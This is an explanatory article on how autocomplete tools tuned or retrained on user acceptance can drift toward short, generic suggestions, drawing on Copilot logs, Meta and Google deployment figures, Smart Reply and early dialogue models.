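# Why autocomplete trained on acceptance drifts toward short, generic suggestions

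## How autocomplete suggestions are shown, accepted and logged

Autocomplete software predicts what a person is about to type and offers to type it for them. Phones have long offered the next word. Newer tools use large language models, which are programs that learn to predict what comes next from very large bodies of text. These tools can offer the rest of a sentence in an email or the whole body of a function in a program. The text shown at the cursor is a *suggestion*, which the user can accept by pressing a key or ignore.

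The companies that sell these tools log which suggestions users accept, and they use the logs to decide what to show and to train later models. But users readily accept some suggestions that save almost no work, such as a closing bracket, which saves one keystroke. A tool tuned for acceptance can therefore score well with these *trivial suggestions*, and a model that its maker repeatedly retrains on accepted text might come to produce little else. How far this happens in practice is uncertain. The evidence consists of one direct offline experiment, theoretical work on retraining, and vendors' accounts of their own products. No public study has yet tracked a deployed model to the point where it produces little but trivial suggestions.

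### From a pause in typing to the Tab key

Suppose a programmer is using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in the Visual Studio Code editor. She writes a comment describing a function that adds up the numbers in an array, types the function's first line, presses Enter and pauses. (The example comes from *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a Visual Studio Code guide for new users.) When she pauses, Copilot gathers the code around the cursor, adds material from her other open files, and sends this text, called the *context* or prompt, to the model. The model returns a continuation, which the editor displays after the cursor in dimmed grey letters known as ghost text.

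A good deal of ordinary software runs before and after the model. *The lifecycle of a code AI completion* (Spiess, 2023) describes it for Cody, the assistant of the code-search company Sourcegraph. Fixed rules first use the cursor's position to guess whether the user wants the rest of one line or a whole block. The software then slides a window over recently viewed files, keeps the passages that overlap most with the few lines above the cursor, and gives them to the model as examples of how the project's code is written. After the model generates text, a clean-up step cuts off anything that runs into a second function and guards against repeating lines already above or below the cursor. For longer suggestions, the model produces several candidates, and the software picks one, marking down those with syntax errors and using the probabilities the model assigned to the text. All this has to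 happen in under a second. Over several months of 2023, Sourcegraph cut the 75th-percentile delay for single-line suggestions from 1.8 seconds to under 0.9, meaning that three in four requests were at least that fast.

The clean-up step affects everything a vendor can later learn from its users, because they react only to text that passed the vendor's rules on length and plausibility. If the software trimmed a twenty-line block to five lines, the log records the user's reaction to the five-line version.

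When the grey text appears, the programmer can press Tab to insert it or Escape to dismiss it. She can also accept only the next word or line. If she keeps typing instead, what she writes replaces the suggestion. This counts as a rejection. Microsoft tells users of its other editor, Visual Studio, to reject a suggestion by continuing to type.

### What a log entry holds

The tool records these events as they occur. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked with logs from Copilot and described an entry with four fields: the time within the session, the action, the context and the suggestion. The action is "shown", "accepted" or "rejected". A few seconds of the programmer's session might leave these entries (the example is invented):

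| Time | Action | Context | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.2 s | shown | the comment and the function's first line | `return numbers.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0);` |
| 43.0 s | accepted | the same | the same |
| 58.6 s | shown | the finished function and a blank line | `console.log(sumNumbers([1, 2]));` |
| 58.8 s | rejected | the same | the same |

Such entries accumulate quickly. Mozannar and colleagues collected 168,807 shown suggestions from two weeks of work by 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with Copilot. Other vendors record more per event. Sourcegraph also logged each suggestion's length in lines and characters, the delay before it appeared, an estimate of how long it stayed on screen, and the number of characters inserted when a user took only part of it. Vendors sometimes have to infer whether a suggestion appeared at all. Spiess explained that in 2023 Visual Studio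 Code did not notify outside vendors when it had displayed their text, so Sourcegraph wrote its own version of the editor's display rules and used it to count shown suggestions.

The user rejected the second suggestion in the table after 0.2 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), a small study of when suggestions should appear, logged the decision time for every suggestion. In its pilot sessions, rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently blind dismissals, in which the grey text appeared while the user was typing and the next keystroke removed it. Such a rejection carries almost no information about the quality of the suggestion. Some slower rejections are uninformative too, because a user who types out exactly the suggested text by hand has not accepted it, even though the prediction was right.

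Some developers of these tools have tried to separate rejected suggestions from ignored ones. Microsoft's draft programming interface for Visual Studio Code distinguishes suggestions the user explicitly rejected from those the user ignored, and flags whether the user's typing differed from the suggested text in the ignored cases. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, on the grounds that these actions are more likely than continued typing to indicate annoyance. By contrast, *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, treats any action other than accepting as a rejection.

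These records leave out what the programmer was doing at the time, which helps a great deal in predicting acceptance. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label 1,096 suggestions with what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from twelve activities or states of mind. A statistical model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time from the log alone and 83.6% of the time with the labels added. The sample is small, but the difference is large. It means that acceptance depends on what the programmer is doing as well as on the suggestion, so a vendor that treats logged acceptances and rejections as judgments of the text alone is training on a lot of noise.

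### Acceptance rate

The commonest summary of such a log is the *acceptance rate*:

acceptance rate = accepted suggestions ÷ suggestions shown

Suppose a programmer sees 40 suggestions in an afternoon. She accepts 10, dismisses 6 with Escape and types past the other 24. Her acceptance rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, and her rate of explicit cancellation, as *Control Models* defines it, is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. If a vendor left out the ignored suggestions, her acceptance rate would be 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5%, so comparing two products means little without knowing which suggestions each vendor counts. Acceptance rate does not depend on the length of the text, so a bracket counts as much as a twelve-line function. It also leaves out the times when the tool showed nothing.

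In 2020 Microsoft was testing IntelliCode Compose, an early tool that suggested whole lines of code, where older tools had suggested a method name or an argument. Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) wrote in *IntelliCode Compose* that they knew of no existing product with a similar experience and found it hard to choose a measure for live use. They settled on two. The surfacing rate was the number of suggestions displayed divided by the number of times the tool could have displayed one, which they took to be after every character typed. The click-through rate, a term from web advertising, was the same as the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted.

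The first published figures, from more than 150,000 requests, were a surfacing rate of 9.2% and a click-through rate of 10%. A suggestion appeared about once in every 11 characters typed, and a user accepted one about once in every 110. Accepted suggestions averaged 25 characters. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues attribute part of the low click-through rate to momentum, since people who are typing steadily do not stop after each keystroke to read the suggestions and often type a few characters past the point where they could have accepted one. By this explanation, the rate depends on typing habits as well as on the model.

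Acceptance rate still spread, for practical reasons. The tool already has to register the Tab key to insert the text, so measuring acceptance takes almost no extra work. The data arrives within seconds and covers every suggestion, without a questionnaire. Spiess called acceptance rate Sourcegraph's most important metric because it combines speed and quality in one number. He reported that Sourcegraph's logging exposed a 50-millisecond slowdown within a few hours, which a survey could not have done. The measure also gained some scientific support when a GitHub study found that it correlated with how productive developers felt. *Control Models* cites that result in favor of the measure.

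Time saved would be a better measure, but it is very hard to estimate. For each suggestion, a vendor would need to know how long the programmer spends checking the text, how long she spends correcting it if she accepts, and how long she would have taken to write the code herself. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict the checking time from Copilot's logs. Their best predictor explained about 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), which was not much better than guessing the median every time, and they expected the other quantities to be even harder to predict. They instead used the *acceptance probability* (the chance that a user accepts a given suggestion in a given context), the one quantity they could estimate well from the logs.

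GitHub still shows corporate customers their acceptance rate, the percentage of suggestions their developers accept, on a dashboard, and advises them that a rising rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness. That reading is reasonable as long as the kind of suggestion stays the same, but it is much less reliable once the vendor selects or trains suggestions for acceptance, as GitHub did with the original Copilot before it began optimizing for other measures too.

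### What vendors do with the logs

One use of the log is to build a *display filter*, a rule or model that decides whether to show a suggestion. A vendor can train a small model on past entries to estimate the probability that a user will accept a new suggestion, and the tool can then hold back suggestions that fall below some threshold. Mozannar and colleagues designed a display filter for Copilot, and GitHub added a minimal version to the product after seeing their early results.

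When the language model produces several candidates for one place in the code, the tool can also use this estimate to rank them and show the one with the highest estimated acceptance probability. Mozannar and colleagues tried this offline to test what such a ranking would favour.

The third use is retraining. In its simplest form, *filtered retraining*, the vendor trains the next model on the current model's suggestions that users accepted. Such data is useful to vendors because it comes from work in progress, while public code repositories hold only the finished product. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub has trained on data from users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since April 24, 2026, unless they opt out. GitHub's announcement lists outputs that the user accepted or modified first among the data it may collect. GitHub did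 not explain how much weight it gives accepted text relative to the rest, so its practice may differ considerably from filtered retraining. It did report that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees had raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. That may mean the suggestions improved, but acceptance rates would also rise if suggestions had merely become easier to accept. Cursor, a rival code editor, moves faster than GitHub, using online reinforcement learning to update its deployed model repeatedly from users' reactions to the model's recent suggestions.

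A filter or ranker selects from text that the language model would have generated anyway. Retraining changes the model, which then generates the suggestions recorded in the next log.

### Fixed points

A process that uses its own results as input can settle into a state that nobody chose. Suppose the owner of a corner shop reorders every Monday exactly what customers bought the week before, and fills any spare shelf with whatever sold fastest. Customers can buy only what is on the shelves, so a product that goes one week without a sale disappears for good, and milk or crisps take its place. After some months the shop stocks only milk, bread and crisps, and each Monday's order is the same as the last. The stock has reached a *fixed point*, a state that the reordering rule leaves unchanged.

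The owner's rule does not make this a good state. Many customers might have liked fresh vegetables, but the sales records no longer show that, and the owner sees only that everything in the shop sells very well. A shop with two hundred products that all sell every week would also be a fixed point. Which one the owner reaches depends on what the shop stocked at first and how evenly early sales were spread across the products.

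An autocomplete model is at a *stable point* if retraining it on the data its own suggestions produce would leave it unchanged. If users accept short, obvious suggestions more often than longer, less obvious ones, each round of training on accepted text could give the next model a larger share of short, obvious examples, and that model would then show more suggestions like them. The process could reach a stable point where most suggestions are trivial and users accept nearly all of them.

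## Why shorter suggestions are accepted more often

Suppose a model gets each line of code right with probability 0.8, as long as the lines before it are right, and a programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is what she wanted. She will accept 80% of one-line suggestions, 64% of two-line suggestions (0.8 × 0.8), and about 33% of five-line suggestions (0.8⁵). The model's accuracy per line is the same at every length, but a longer suggestion has more lines that could be wrong.

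Mozannar and colleagues inferred from this that any tool that picks suggestions by acceptance probability can improve its chances by offering a multi-line answer one line at a time. When the answer roughly matches what the programmer wants, the first line is more likely to be right than the whole.

Real programmers are less strict than the one in the example, and will accept a block that is nearly right and fix it, or take only the first line. Lines also differ in difficulty, and a model that gets the first half of a loop right will often get the second half right too, so long suggestions should do somewhat better than the multiplication implies. But longer stretches of code do go wrong more often. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes a test in which the team removed code from short Python functions, had the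 model fill the gap, and ran the result against unit tests. The model Microsoft later deployed passed 93.7% of the time when the gap was a single line and 82.3% when it was several. An early version had scored 79.6% and 53.9%, so the difference shrank from about 26 points to 11 as the model improved. These rates measure only whether the code works, and a programmer can still reject working code because she had something else in mind.

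### When a suggestion saves time

A high acceptance probability is only worth having if accepting saves work. Mozannar and colleagues defined the saving as the time the programmer would expect to spend without the suggestion minus the time she would expect to spend with it. If she checks the suggestion and rejects it, she still has to write the code. She may also lose time waiting for the suggestion to appear, though the delay costs her nothing if she was not expecting one. This gives:

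time saved = writing − [checking + P(accept) × editing + P(reject) × writing after a rejection] − latency

The tool should show the suggestion only if the result is positive. The formula becomes simpler if a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders the programmer, so that the code takes as long to write after a rejection as it would have taken anyway:

time saved = P(accept) × (writing − editing) − checking − latency

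Setting the time saved to zero gives the break-even acceptance probability, which Mozannar and colleagues call P*:

P* = (checking + latency) ÷ (writing − editing)

If the programmer's probability of accepting a suggestion is below P*, the suggestion takes more of her time on average than it saves. P* rises with the time it takes to check the suggestion and falls with the amount of writing it replaces. P* can exceed 1, in which case the tool should never show the suggestion. The derivation also assumes that a programmer either accepts or rejects each suggestion, and that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. The first assumption was nearly true of the Copilot logs, where users browsed through alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions.

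The figures in the following example are invented. They assume that the programmer never edits what she accepts and never waits for a suggestion.

| Suggestion | Acceptance probability | Time to type | Time to check | Average time saved | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 95% | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | about 0 s | 100% |
| One line | 80% | 5 s | 1 s | 3 s | 20% |
| Five-line block | 33% | 25 s | 4 s | 4.2 s | 16% |

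The one-line suggestion saves an average of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 seconds. The bracket loses an average of 0.025 seconds (0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025). Reading the bracket takes as long as typing it, so the programmer would have to accept every one to break even.

Ranking the suggestions by acceptance probability puts the bracket first and the block last, the reverse of their order by time saved. A fixed cutoff on acceptance probability would not help much either. A 50% cutoff would hide the block and keep the bracket. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a cutoff at or below the smallest P* of any suggestion will hide only suggestions that waste time, and they base their method for hiding suggestions on this. In the example, that cutoff would be 16%, and the tool would still show the bracket.

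In practice, both the checking time and the value of a rejection are uncertain. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes, citing earlier research, that developers often accept a snippet and check it later. The time between the grey text appearing and the developer pressing Tab therefore understates the true checking time, probably most for long blocks, which have more to check. That would make long blocks look better in the logs than they are.

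A rejected suggestion may still help the programmer, which would favour blocks. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) object in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that earlier work, including that of Mozannar and colleagues, leaves out this benefit. Their example is a programmer who can't quite recall a function's name and is offered the right function with the wrong arguments. If a rejected block in the table saved her 2 seconds in this way, the average saving from a block would rise from 4.2 to 5.5 seconds and its P* would fall from 16% to about 9%. A bracket is unlikely to remind a programmer of something she had forgotten, so this correction should matter more for longer suggestions.

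### One block or five single lines

The table understates the benefit of one-line suggestions, because a tool that works line by line would offer five of them over the same stretch of code. At 3 seconds each, they would save 15 seconds, compared with 4.2 for the block. The block saves less because rejecting it for one wrong line also discards the other four, which may have been right. With one-line suggestions, the programmer writes only the rejected line herself, and the next suggestion starts from correct code.

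The formula gives the same answer if applied carefully. Mozannar and colleagues say that the writing and editing times should include any help the programmer gets from later suggestions. With one-line suggestions available, she can write the five lines in 10 seconds instead of 25. Showing her the block first would then slow her down by about 0.7 seconds on average, because two times in three she would spend 4 seconds checking it and still have 10 seconds of work to do. On these numbers, a vendor that tuned its tool for acceptance and ended up with one-line suggestions would have helped its users.

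This changes if each suggestion also interrupts the programmer. Grey text of any length can break a train of thought. If each interruption loses 3 seconds beyond the reading time, a one-line suggestion saves 3 − 3 = 0 seconds, and five of them also save nothing. The block still saves 4.2 − 3 = 1.2 seconds because it interrupts only once. Five one-line suggestions and one block break even at about 2.7 seconds per interruption. Above 4.2 seconds the block loses time too, and the tool would do better to show nothing. With these figures, the block is the best choice only in the fairly narrow range between those two values.

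The 3 seconds is an assumption, and the actual time lost must vary a great deal between suggestions. A programmer who types straight through the grey text, as in the blind dismissals that *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* recorded, probably loses almost no time. A programmer who stops to work out what an unexpected line is for could lose much more than 3 seconds. One likely reason is that developers use these tools either to speed up code they already have in mind or to explore what they might write, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research on the mental effort of switching between the two.

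A better model also makes the block more attractive. If each line is right with probability 0.95, the programmer accepts 77% of five-line blocks. Before subtracting attention time, the block then saves about 15.3 seconds and the five single lines save 18.8, so the break-even attention time per suggestion drops from 2.7 seconds to less than one. Partial acceptance has a similar effect, even with the weaker model. If each line is right with probability 0.8 and the programmer can keep the good lines at the start of a block and discard the rest, she keeps about 2.7 lines on average. The block then saves about 9.4 seconds before subtracting attention time, and it is better than the single lines if each suggestion takes more than about 1.4 seconds of attention.

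So a short suggestion is worse for the programmer when typing it takes no longer than checking it, as with the bracket, or when an interruption loses her a lot of time compared with the few seconds that each line saves. Otherwise she may well be better off with the short ones. You can't tell these cases apart from the acceptance rate, which is 80% for the single lines and 33% for the block whether an interruption loses her no time or 3 seconds.

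### Ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance

Mozannar and colleagues tested their prediction about short suggestions in an offline experiment. They trained a model on the Copilot logs to estimate acceptance probability from the text of the prompt and the suggestion, without any data about the user's session. They then applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with a docstring, which describes what the function should do, and a correct solution. The solutions have at least two lines and typically about seven.

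For every problem, they built the candidates by cutting the correct solution after each token, which is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit. If the solution was `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates included `return` alone and the complete line. The longest candidate was always the full solution, and they wanted the ranker to put it, or something close to it, at the top. They ran the test with four prompts: the docstring alone, and the docstring followed by the first one, two or three lines of the solution.

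With only the docstring in the prompt, the ranker did not favor any length. Its top-ranked cuts were spread almost evenly from the first token to the full solution. The largest gap between their distribution and a perfectly even one was 0.06 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.53), well within what chance would produce. This is still a poor result, because the ranker was as likely to put a fragment at the top as something close to the whole function.

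When the prompt already contained some code, shorter pieces of the solution ranked much higher. The top-ranked candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if the endpoints had been spread evenly. For at least 40 problems, it was only the first token. A tool that followed this ranking would often have offered a programmer one token when it had the rest of a correct function available.

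Every candidate was the opening of a correct solution, so the ranker could not have marked the long ones down for real errors. It had learned from the logs what kinds of text people accept, and in the middle of a function this led it to favour short openings. A ranker that a vendor trained on its own logs would presumably learn something similar. However, a deployed tool would rarely choose among candidates like these. Cutting after every token produces many fragments that no language model would offer as a finished suggestion, which gave the ranker more chances to go wrong than it would have in normal use.

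Mozannar and colleagues add two limitations of their own. The ranker learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so if Copilot tended to show short ones, some of the preference may come from Copilot's habits. Maximizing acceptance would not correct such a habit. They also warn that the numerical summaries of the text that the ranker worked from may have introduced a bias, which fine-tuning a full language model might have avoided. Even so, these summaries predicted acceptance reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.701. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

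They describe the result as "some evidence" that optimizing for acceptance can favour shorter suggestions. Later work has sometimes put it more strongly. De Moor and colleagues, for example, cite it as a general finding that optimizing the acceptance rate produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because no programmer saw the suggestions and nobody measured how useful they were.

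An appendix to the same paper, however, reports low predicted acceptance for some of the shortest suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues applied a model trained on the large set of logs to 1,029 accepted and rejected suggestions from their earlier study of 21 programmers. They found two groups among the suggestions with the lowest predicted acceptance. The first was single punctuation marks, such as a bracket, a colon or a semicolon, which they suspected were too small for anyone to notice. The second was completions that started in the middle of a word, such as `agonal()` for a programmer who had typed the first two letters of `diagonal()`. They suspected that the programmer was already typing the word and that the interruption outweighed the benefit of the saved keystrokes.

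These model predictions and untested explanations suggest that the 95% in the table may be too high for a real bracket. Acceptance may be highest for suggestions of a word or a short line, which users are more likely to notice than a bracket and which are still short enough to be right. If so, a tool tuned for acceptance would drift toward suggestions of that size, and lone brackets would be less of a concern.

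The same appendix reports that suggestion length was one of the two most useful inputs for predicting acceptance in these logs, along with the confidence Copilot's model assigned to the text. Those two inputs alone gave an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the full set. These results do not show that shortening a suggestion would have made someone accept it, and Mozannar and colleagues caution against interpreting them causally.

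### Length and acceptance in deployed tools

The published figures from deployed tools do not show lower acceptance rates for multi-line suggestions than for single-line ones. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) cites figures that Google published in 2022 for its internal completion tool, with acceptance rates of 25% for single-line suggestions (more than 10,000 users) and 34% for multi-line ones (more than 5,000 users). In *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) report a rate of about 29% for both kinds in CodeCompose, the assistant Meta's own engineers use.

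Both companies offered multi-line suggestions at different moments from single-line ones. CodeCompose generated a multi-line suggestion only in a few situations, such as when the cursor was at the end of the innermost block of code, when the engineer had just typed the first line of a new function, or when she asked for one with a shortcut. In most other places it offered a single line. Meta chose these positions so that suggestions would not move the code the engineer was reading, but they are also places where a programmer is likely to want several lines. Google was more selective, according to Dunay and colleagues, and filtered its multi-line suggestions by checking how they fitted the surrounding code. The acceptance rates for long suggestions therefore come from favourable moments, while those for short suggestions come from ordinary ones. They show that a vendor can keep acceptance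 up with longer suggestions if it chooses when to offer them.

Meta counted a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds. This rule excludes most of the suggestions that engineers typed past without reading. It probably raises the measured acceptance rate of long suggestions more than that of short ones, because an engineer typing quickly is less likely to read five lines than one.

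Before releasing multi-line suggestions, the team at Meta expected them to take more mental effort to review, and thought some engineers might prefer a series of single-line suggestions to one or two longer blocks. One engineer's feedback closely matches the argument from probability. The engineer wrote that the first lines of a suggestion were often quite good, but that the suggestion then became too ambitious and went on for several lines that had less to do with what the engineer was trying to write. Still, fewer than 0.1% of users switched multi-line suggestions off.

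Engineers accepted multi-line and single-line suggestions at equal rates, but the accepted multi-line suggestions were nearly four times as long. They made up 16% of the suggestions displayed and 42% of the characters accepted. The share of keystrokes saved rose from 9% to 17% over the period. About half of that gain came with the multi-line release, and the rest came when Meta switched to a better model. Multi-line suggestions also displaced some single-line ones, because engineers typed past the point where a faster, shorter suggestion would have appeared. Savings from single-line suggestions fell from 9% to 8% of keystrokes until the new model arrived, a small loss compared with the 5% that multi-line suggestions added.

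Speed also affects these numbers. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported a 22% acceptance rate for an earlier version of CodeCompose, which offered only single lines, under the same 750-millisecond rule. By the time the rate reached 29%, Meta had changed the model and cut the median delay for multi-line suggestions from 2 seconds to 0.75. One of the speed improvements raised the acceptance rate by 8% and the average length of accepted suggestions by 3%, so acceptance and length can rise together. The number of lines is also a rough measure of how much text a tool offers. Ansible Lightspeed, which writes configuration files, averages 6.13 lines per suggestion but only 20.1 tokens, while Meta allowed up to 25 tokens in a single-line suggestion.

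All of these figures come from older models. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 30% for JetBrains' cloud-based completion, close to the 27.5% reported for Copilot in 2022, but does not break it down by length. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on length. It analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company saw over six months. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in length, whether measured in lines or characters.

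This is evidence against a strong length effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Jiang and colleagues called a difference significant only if it passed a statistical test and was large enough to matter in practice. They measured size with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random accepted suggestion is longer than a random rejected one, minus the probability that it is shorter. They required a value of at least 0.147 in either direction. If there were no ties, the rejected suggestion could be longer in up to 57% of pairs without the difference counting as significant.

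By contrast, they also found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers whose suggestions had been longer than average over the previous week. Perhaps the model could predict further ahead in the kind of work those developers did. Users could also set a maximum length, so perhaps people who like the tool let it write more. Differences between developers generally predicted acceptance much better than the features of a single suggestion did. A developer's past acceptance rate, for example, was one of the best predictors of whether she would accept the next suggestion. Such differences could hide an effect of length or create the appearance of one.

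A randomized experiment avoids this problem, and Microsoft has published one that comes close to testing this question. Copilot normally shows the most relevant part of a suggestion immediately and reveals the rest gradually, so the programmer can read it in stages. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes an experiment that turned this feature off for a random group of users while keeping the model the same. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 10.2%. Retained characters, meaning accepted text still in the file after 30 seconds, fell by only 1.3%, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points either way.

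Breaking the text into stages produced more acceptances but no measurable gain in the amount of code that people kept. This is consistent with programmers accepting similar text in smaller pieces, but the experiment does not establish that they did. Users in the group without the feature also saw 6.5% fewer suggestions, which accounts for more than half of the fall in acceptances. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a real loss of several percent in retained code.

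The same team may have run into a drawback of short suggestions when it tried to replace Copilot's separate completion model with one that handled every kind of edit. The new model's completions were shorter, and users kept 19% fewer characters. The team hypothesized that developers accept a promising start, then rewrite or delete it when the rest of the code is missing. If that is right, programmers accept some short suggestions on a first impression and soon change their minds. But accepted suggestions also fell by 22%, so the shorter text did not lead to more acceptances in this case. The team then trained the model to produce more complete suggestions, and the average insertion grew from 38 characters to 59. Users still kept fewer characters with several of the later versions than with the old system, which suggests that incomplete suggestions were at most part of the problem.

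## Why generic suggestions are accepted more often

A suggestion can also be easy to accept because it is vague. Suppose a colleague emails to ask whether Thursday's review can move to Friday at two, and the person replying wants to say one of five things. Each has an invented probability of being the intended reply, given the context available to the tool.

| What she means to say | Probability |
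|---|---|
| Yes, and I'll move the room booking | 25% |
| Yes, and I'll send the slides beforehand | 20% |
| Yes, and I'll tell the client | 15% |
| No, I'm away on Friday | 20% |
| I have to check first | 20% |

"Sounds good" fits the first three meanings, although it leaves something out each time, so she could tolerate it 60% of the time. The best specific reply, "Sounds good, I'll move the room booking", fits only the first meaning, so it would work 25% of the time.

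In general, the acceptance probability of a suggestion *s* in a context *c* is a sum over the user's possible intentions *i*:

P(accept s | c) = Σᵢ P(i | c) × P(accept s | i, c)

A generic suggestion has a fair chance of being accepted for many of the things a user might intend to write, and these all contribute to its overall chance of acceptance. Users are likely to accept a specific suggestion only if they have one particular intention, and almost never otherwise.

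The effect of being generic is separate from the effect of length. "Thanks for getting in touch, I'll have a look and get back to you as soon as I can" fits thousands of emails despite its nineteen words, while the three-word "No, away Friday" fits very few. The extra words add little risk because they commit the writer to almost nothing. A vendor that corrected its ranking for length would still favour vague text.

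The 60% assumes that she accepts "Sounds good" whenever it would do. If she accepted it only half of those times, its acceptance rate would be 30%, still above the specific reply's 25%. The specific reply would win only if she accepted "Sounds good" in less than about 42% of the cases it fits (0.25 ÷ 0.60). Better information about her intentions narrows the gap. If the tool had data showing that she manages the room, so that the first meaning had a probability of 70% and the other two yeses a combined 10%, the specific reply would win if she rejected "Sounds good" in more than an eighth of the cases it fits.

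Even in the original example, the specific reply can save more time on average than the vague one. Suppose "Sounds good" takes 3 seconds to type on a phone and half a second to read, and the longer reply takes 12 seconds to type and 1 to read. If she accepts the vague reply 60% of the time and always adds whatever it left out, it saves an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3 seconds. The specific reply, accepted 25% of the time, saves 0.25 × 12 − 1 = 2 seconds.

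Programmers also accept vague suggestions in code. A programmer writing a function that reads a date from a string might type `if not text:` and pause. She may want to return nothing, stop with an error, fall back on today's date or skip the record. `return None` runs without an error in most of these cases, and she may accept it meaning to come back later. A stock error such as `raise ValueError("Invalid input")` has the same appeal. A message that named the missing field would help whoever has to trace the fault months later, but a model is less likely to guess the one she wants. The acceptance log doesn't record the extra work that a generic suggestion causes later.

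The best-documented cases of generic output come from email and chatbots, and they arose from training on likelihood, before any retraining on acceptance.

### "I love you" in Smart Reply

In November 2015, Google launched Smart Reply, which offered three short replies to an email for the user to tap or ignore. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes an early prototype that suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. The developers had trained the network to give high probability to replies people had sent, and "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all common. When an incoming message gave few clues about the reply, these were the safest guesses.

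Specific replies are at a disadvantage because people word them in so many ways. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), the technical paper on the system, reports that more than 40% of a sample of 10 million short replies occurred only once. It also reports results for a baseline that ignored the incoming email and ranked replies by how common they were. For 32% of test messages, this baseline ranked the reply the person had sent in the top ten of roughly 18,000 candidates (a figure implied by the score of a random ranking). The full network did so for 48%.

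Google first corrected for this by dividing a reply's likelihood by a measure of how common the reply was overall. Suppose "I love you" has a probability of 2% both after a message about a meeting and across all mail, while "Friday works" has a probability of 1% after that message and 0.05% across all mail. "I love you" ranks first by likelihood alone, but after the division it scores 1 and "Friday works" scores 20.

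The published version of this penalty was light and had a limited effect. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the top ten replies without the penalty were nine ways of saying yes and the question "What time?". The penalty removed the very generic "Yes!", but it also removed the question, so all ten replies then said yes.

Kannan and colleagues therefore added rules for choosing the three suggestions. They grouped replies by intent, and the software showed at most one from each group. If the top replies included a positive reply but no refusal, the software ran a second search among refusals only and put the best one in third place. The user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version of the system that kept both rules.

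When the team switched these rules off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. So acceptance can reward variety when a tool shows several suggestions. In the example of the moved review, "Sounds good", "Sorry, I can't" and "Let me check" would cover every meaning, and a second yes would add nothing. But all three are vague, and an autocomplete tool that shows one suggestion at the cursor gains nothing by covering a second intention. Kannan and colleagues also report, without figures, that people in their user studies found suggestions most useful when they were highly specific to the message and differed in intent.

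Google's product announcement, *Computer, respond to this email*, credits staff feedback with getting rid of the suggested reply "I love you", and adds that the replies users choose or ignore help to improve later suggestions. Users' reactions worked against this generic reply, presumably because few people want to send it to a colleague, but they would not have worked against "Sounds good". Unlike likelihood, which favours what people often write, acceptance favours what they will tolerate, which can include text they would never have written themselves.

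### "I don't know" in dialogue models

Chatbots of the same period also favored generic replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles. Its top answer to "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". For the question about its name, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91 per token, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert", or about 40% and 21% per token.

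Four stock lines ("I don't know", two longer sentences beginning with "I don't", and "Oh my god") made up 32% of everything the model produced, although "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences. Searching for the single most probable reply every time exaggerated a modest tendency in the data. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that this search favors dull replies because they are more alike than interesting ones. For example, the probability of a reply that gives a name is split among "My name is Robert" and the same sentence with John, Peter and every other name.

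Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply *T* to a message *S* by a different score:

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The first term is the ordinary likelihood of the reply given the message. The second subtracts a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the message was, and λ sets its size. At λ = 0 the score is plain likelihood. At λ = 1 it is the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply, a measure of how much more probable the reply becomes once the message is known, and has the same form as Google's division. By Bayes' theorem, ranking replies by this score is equivalent to ranking them by

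(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

where the new term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. "I'm twenty-eight" gives the question away, and "I don't know" gives almost nothing away.

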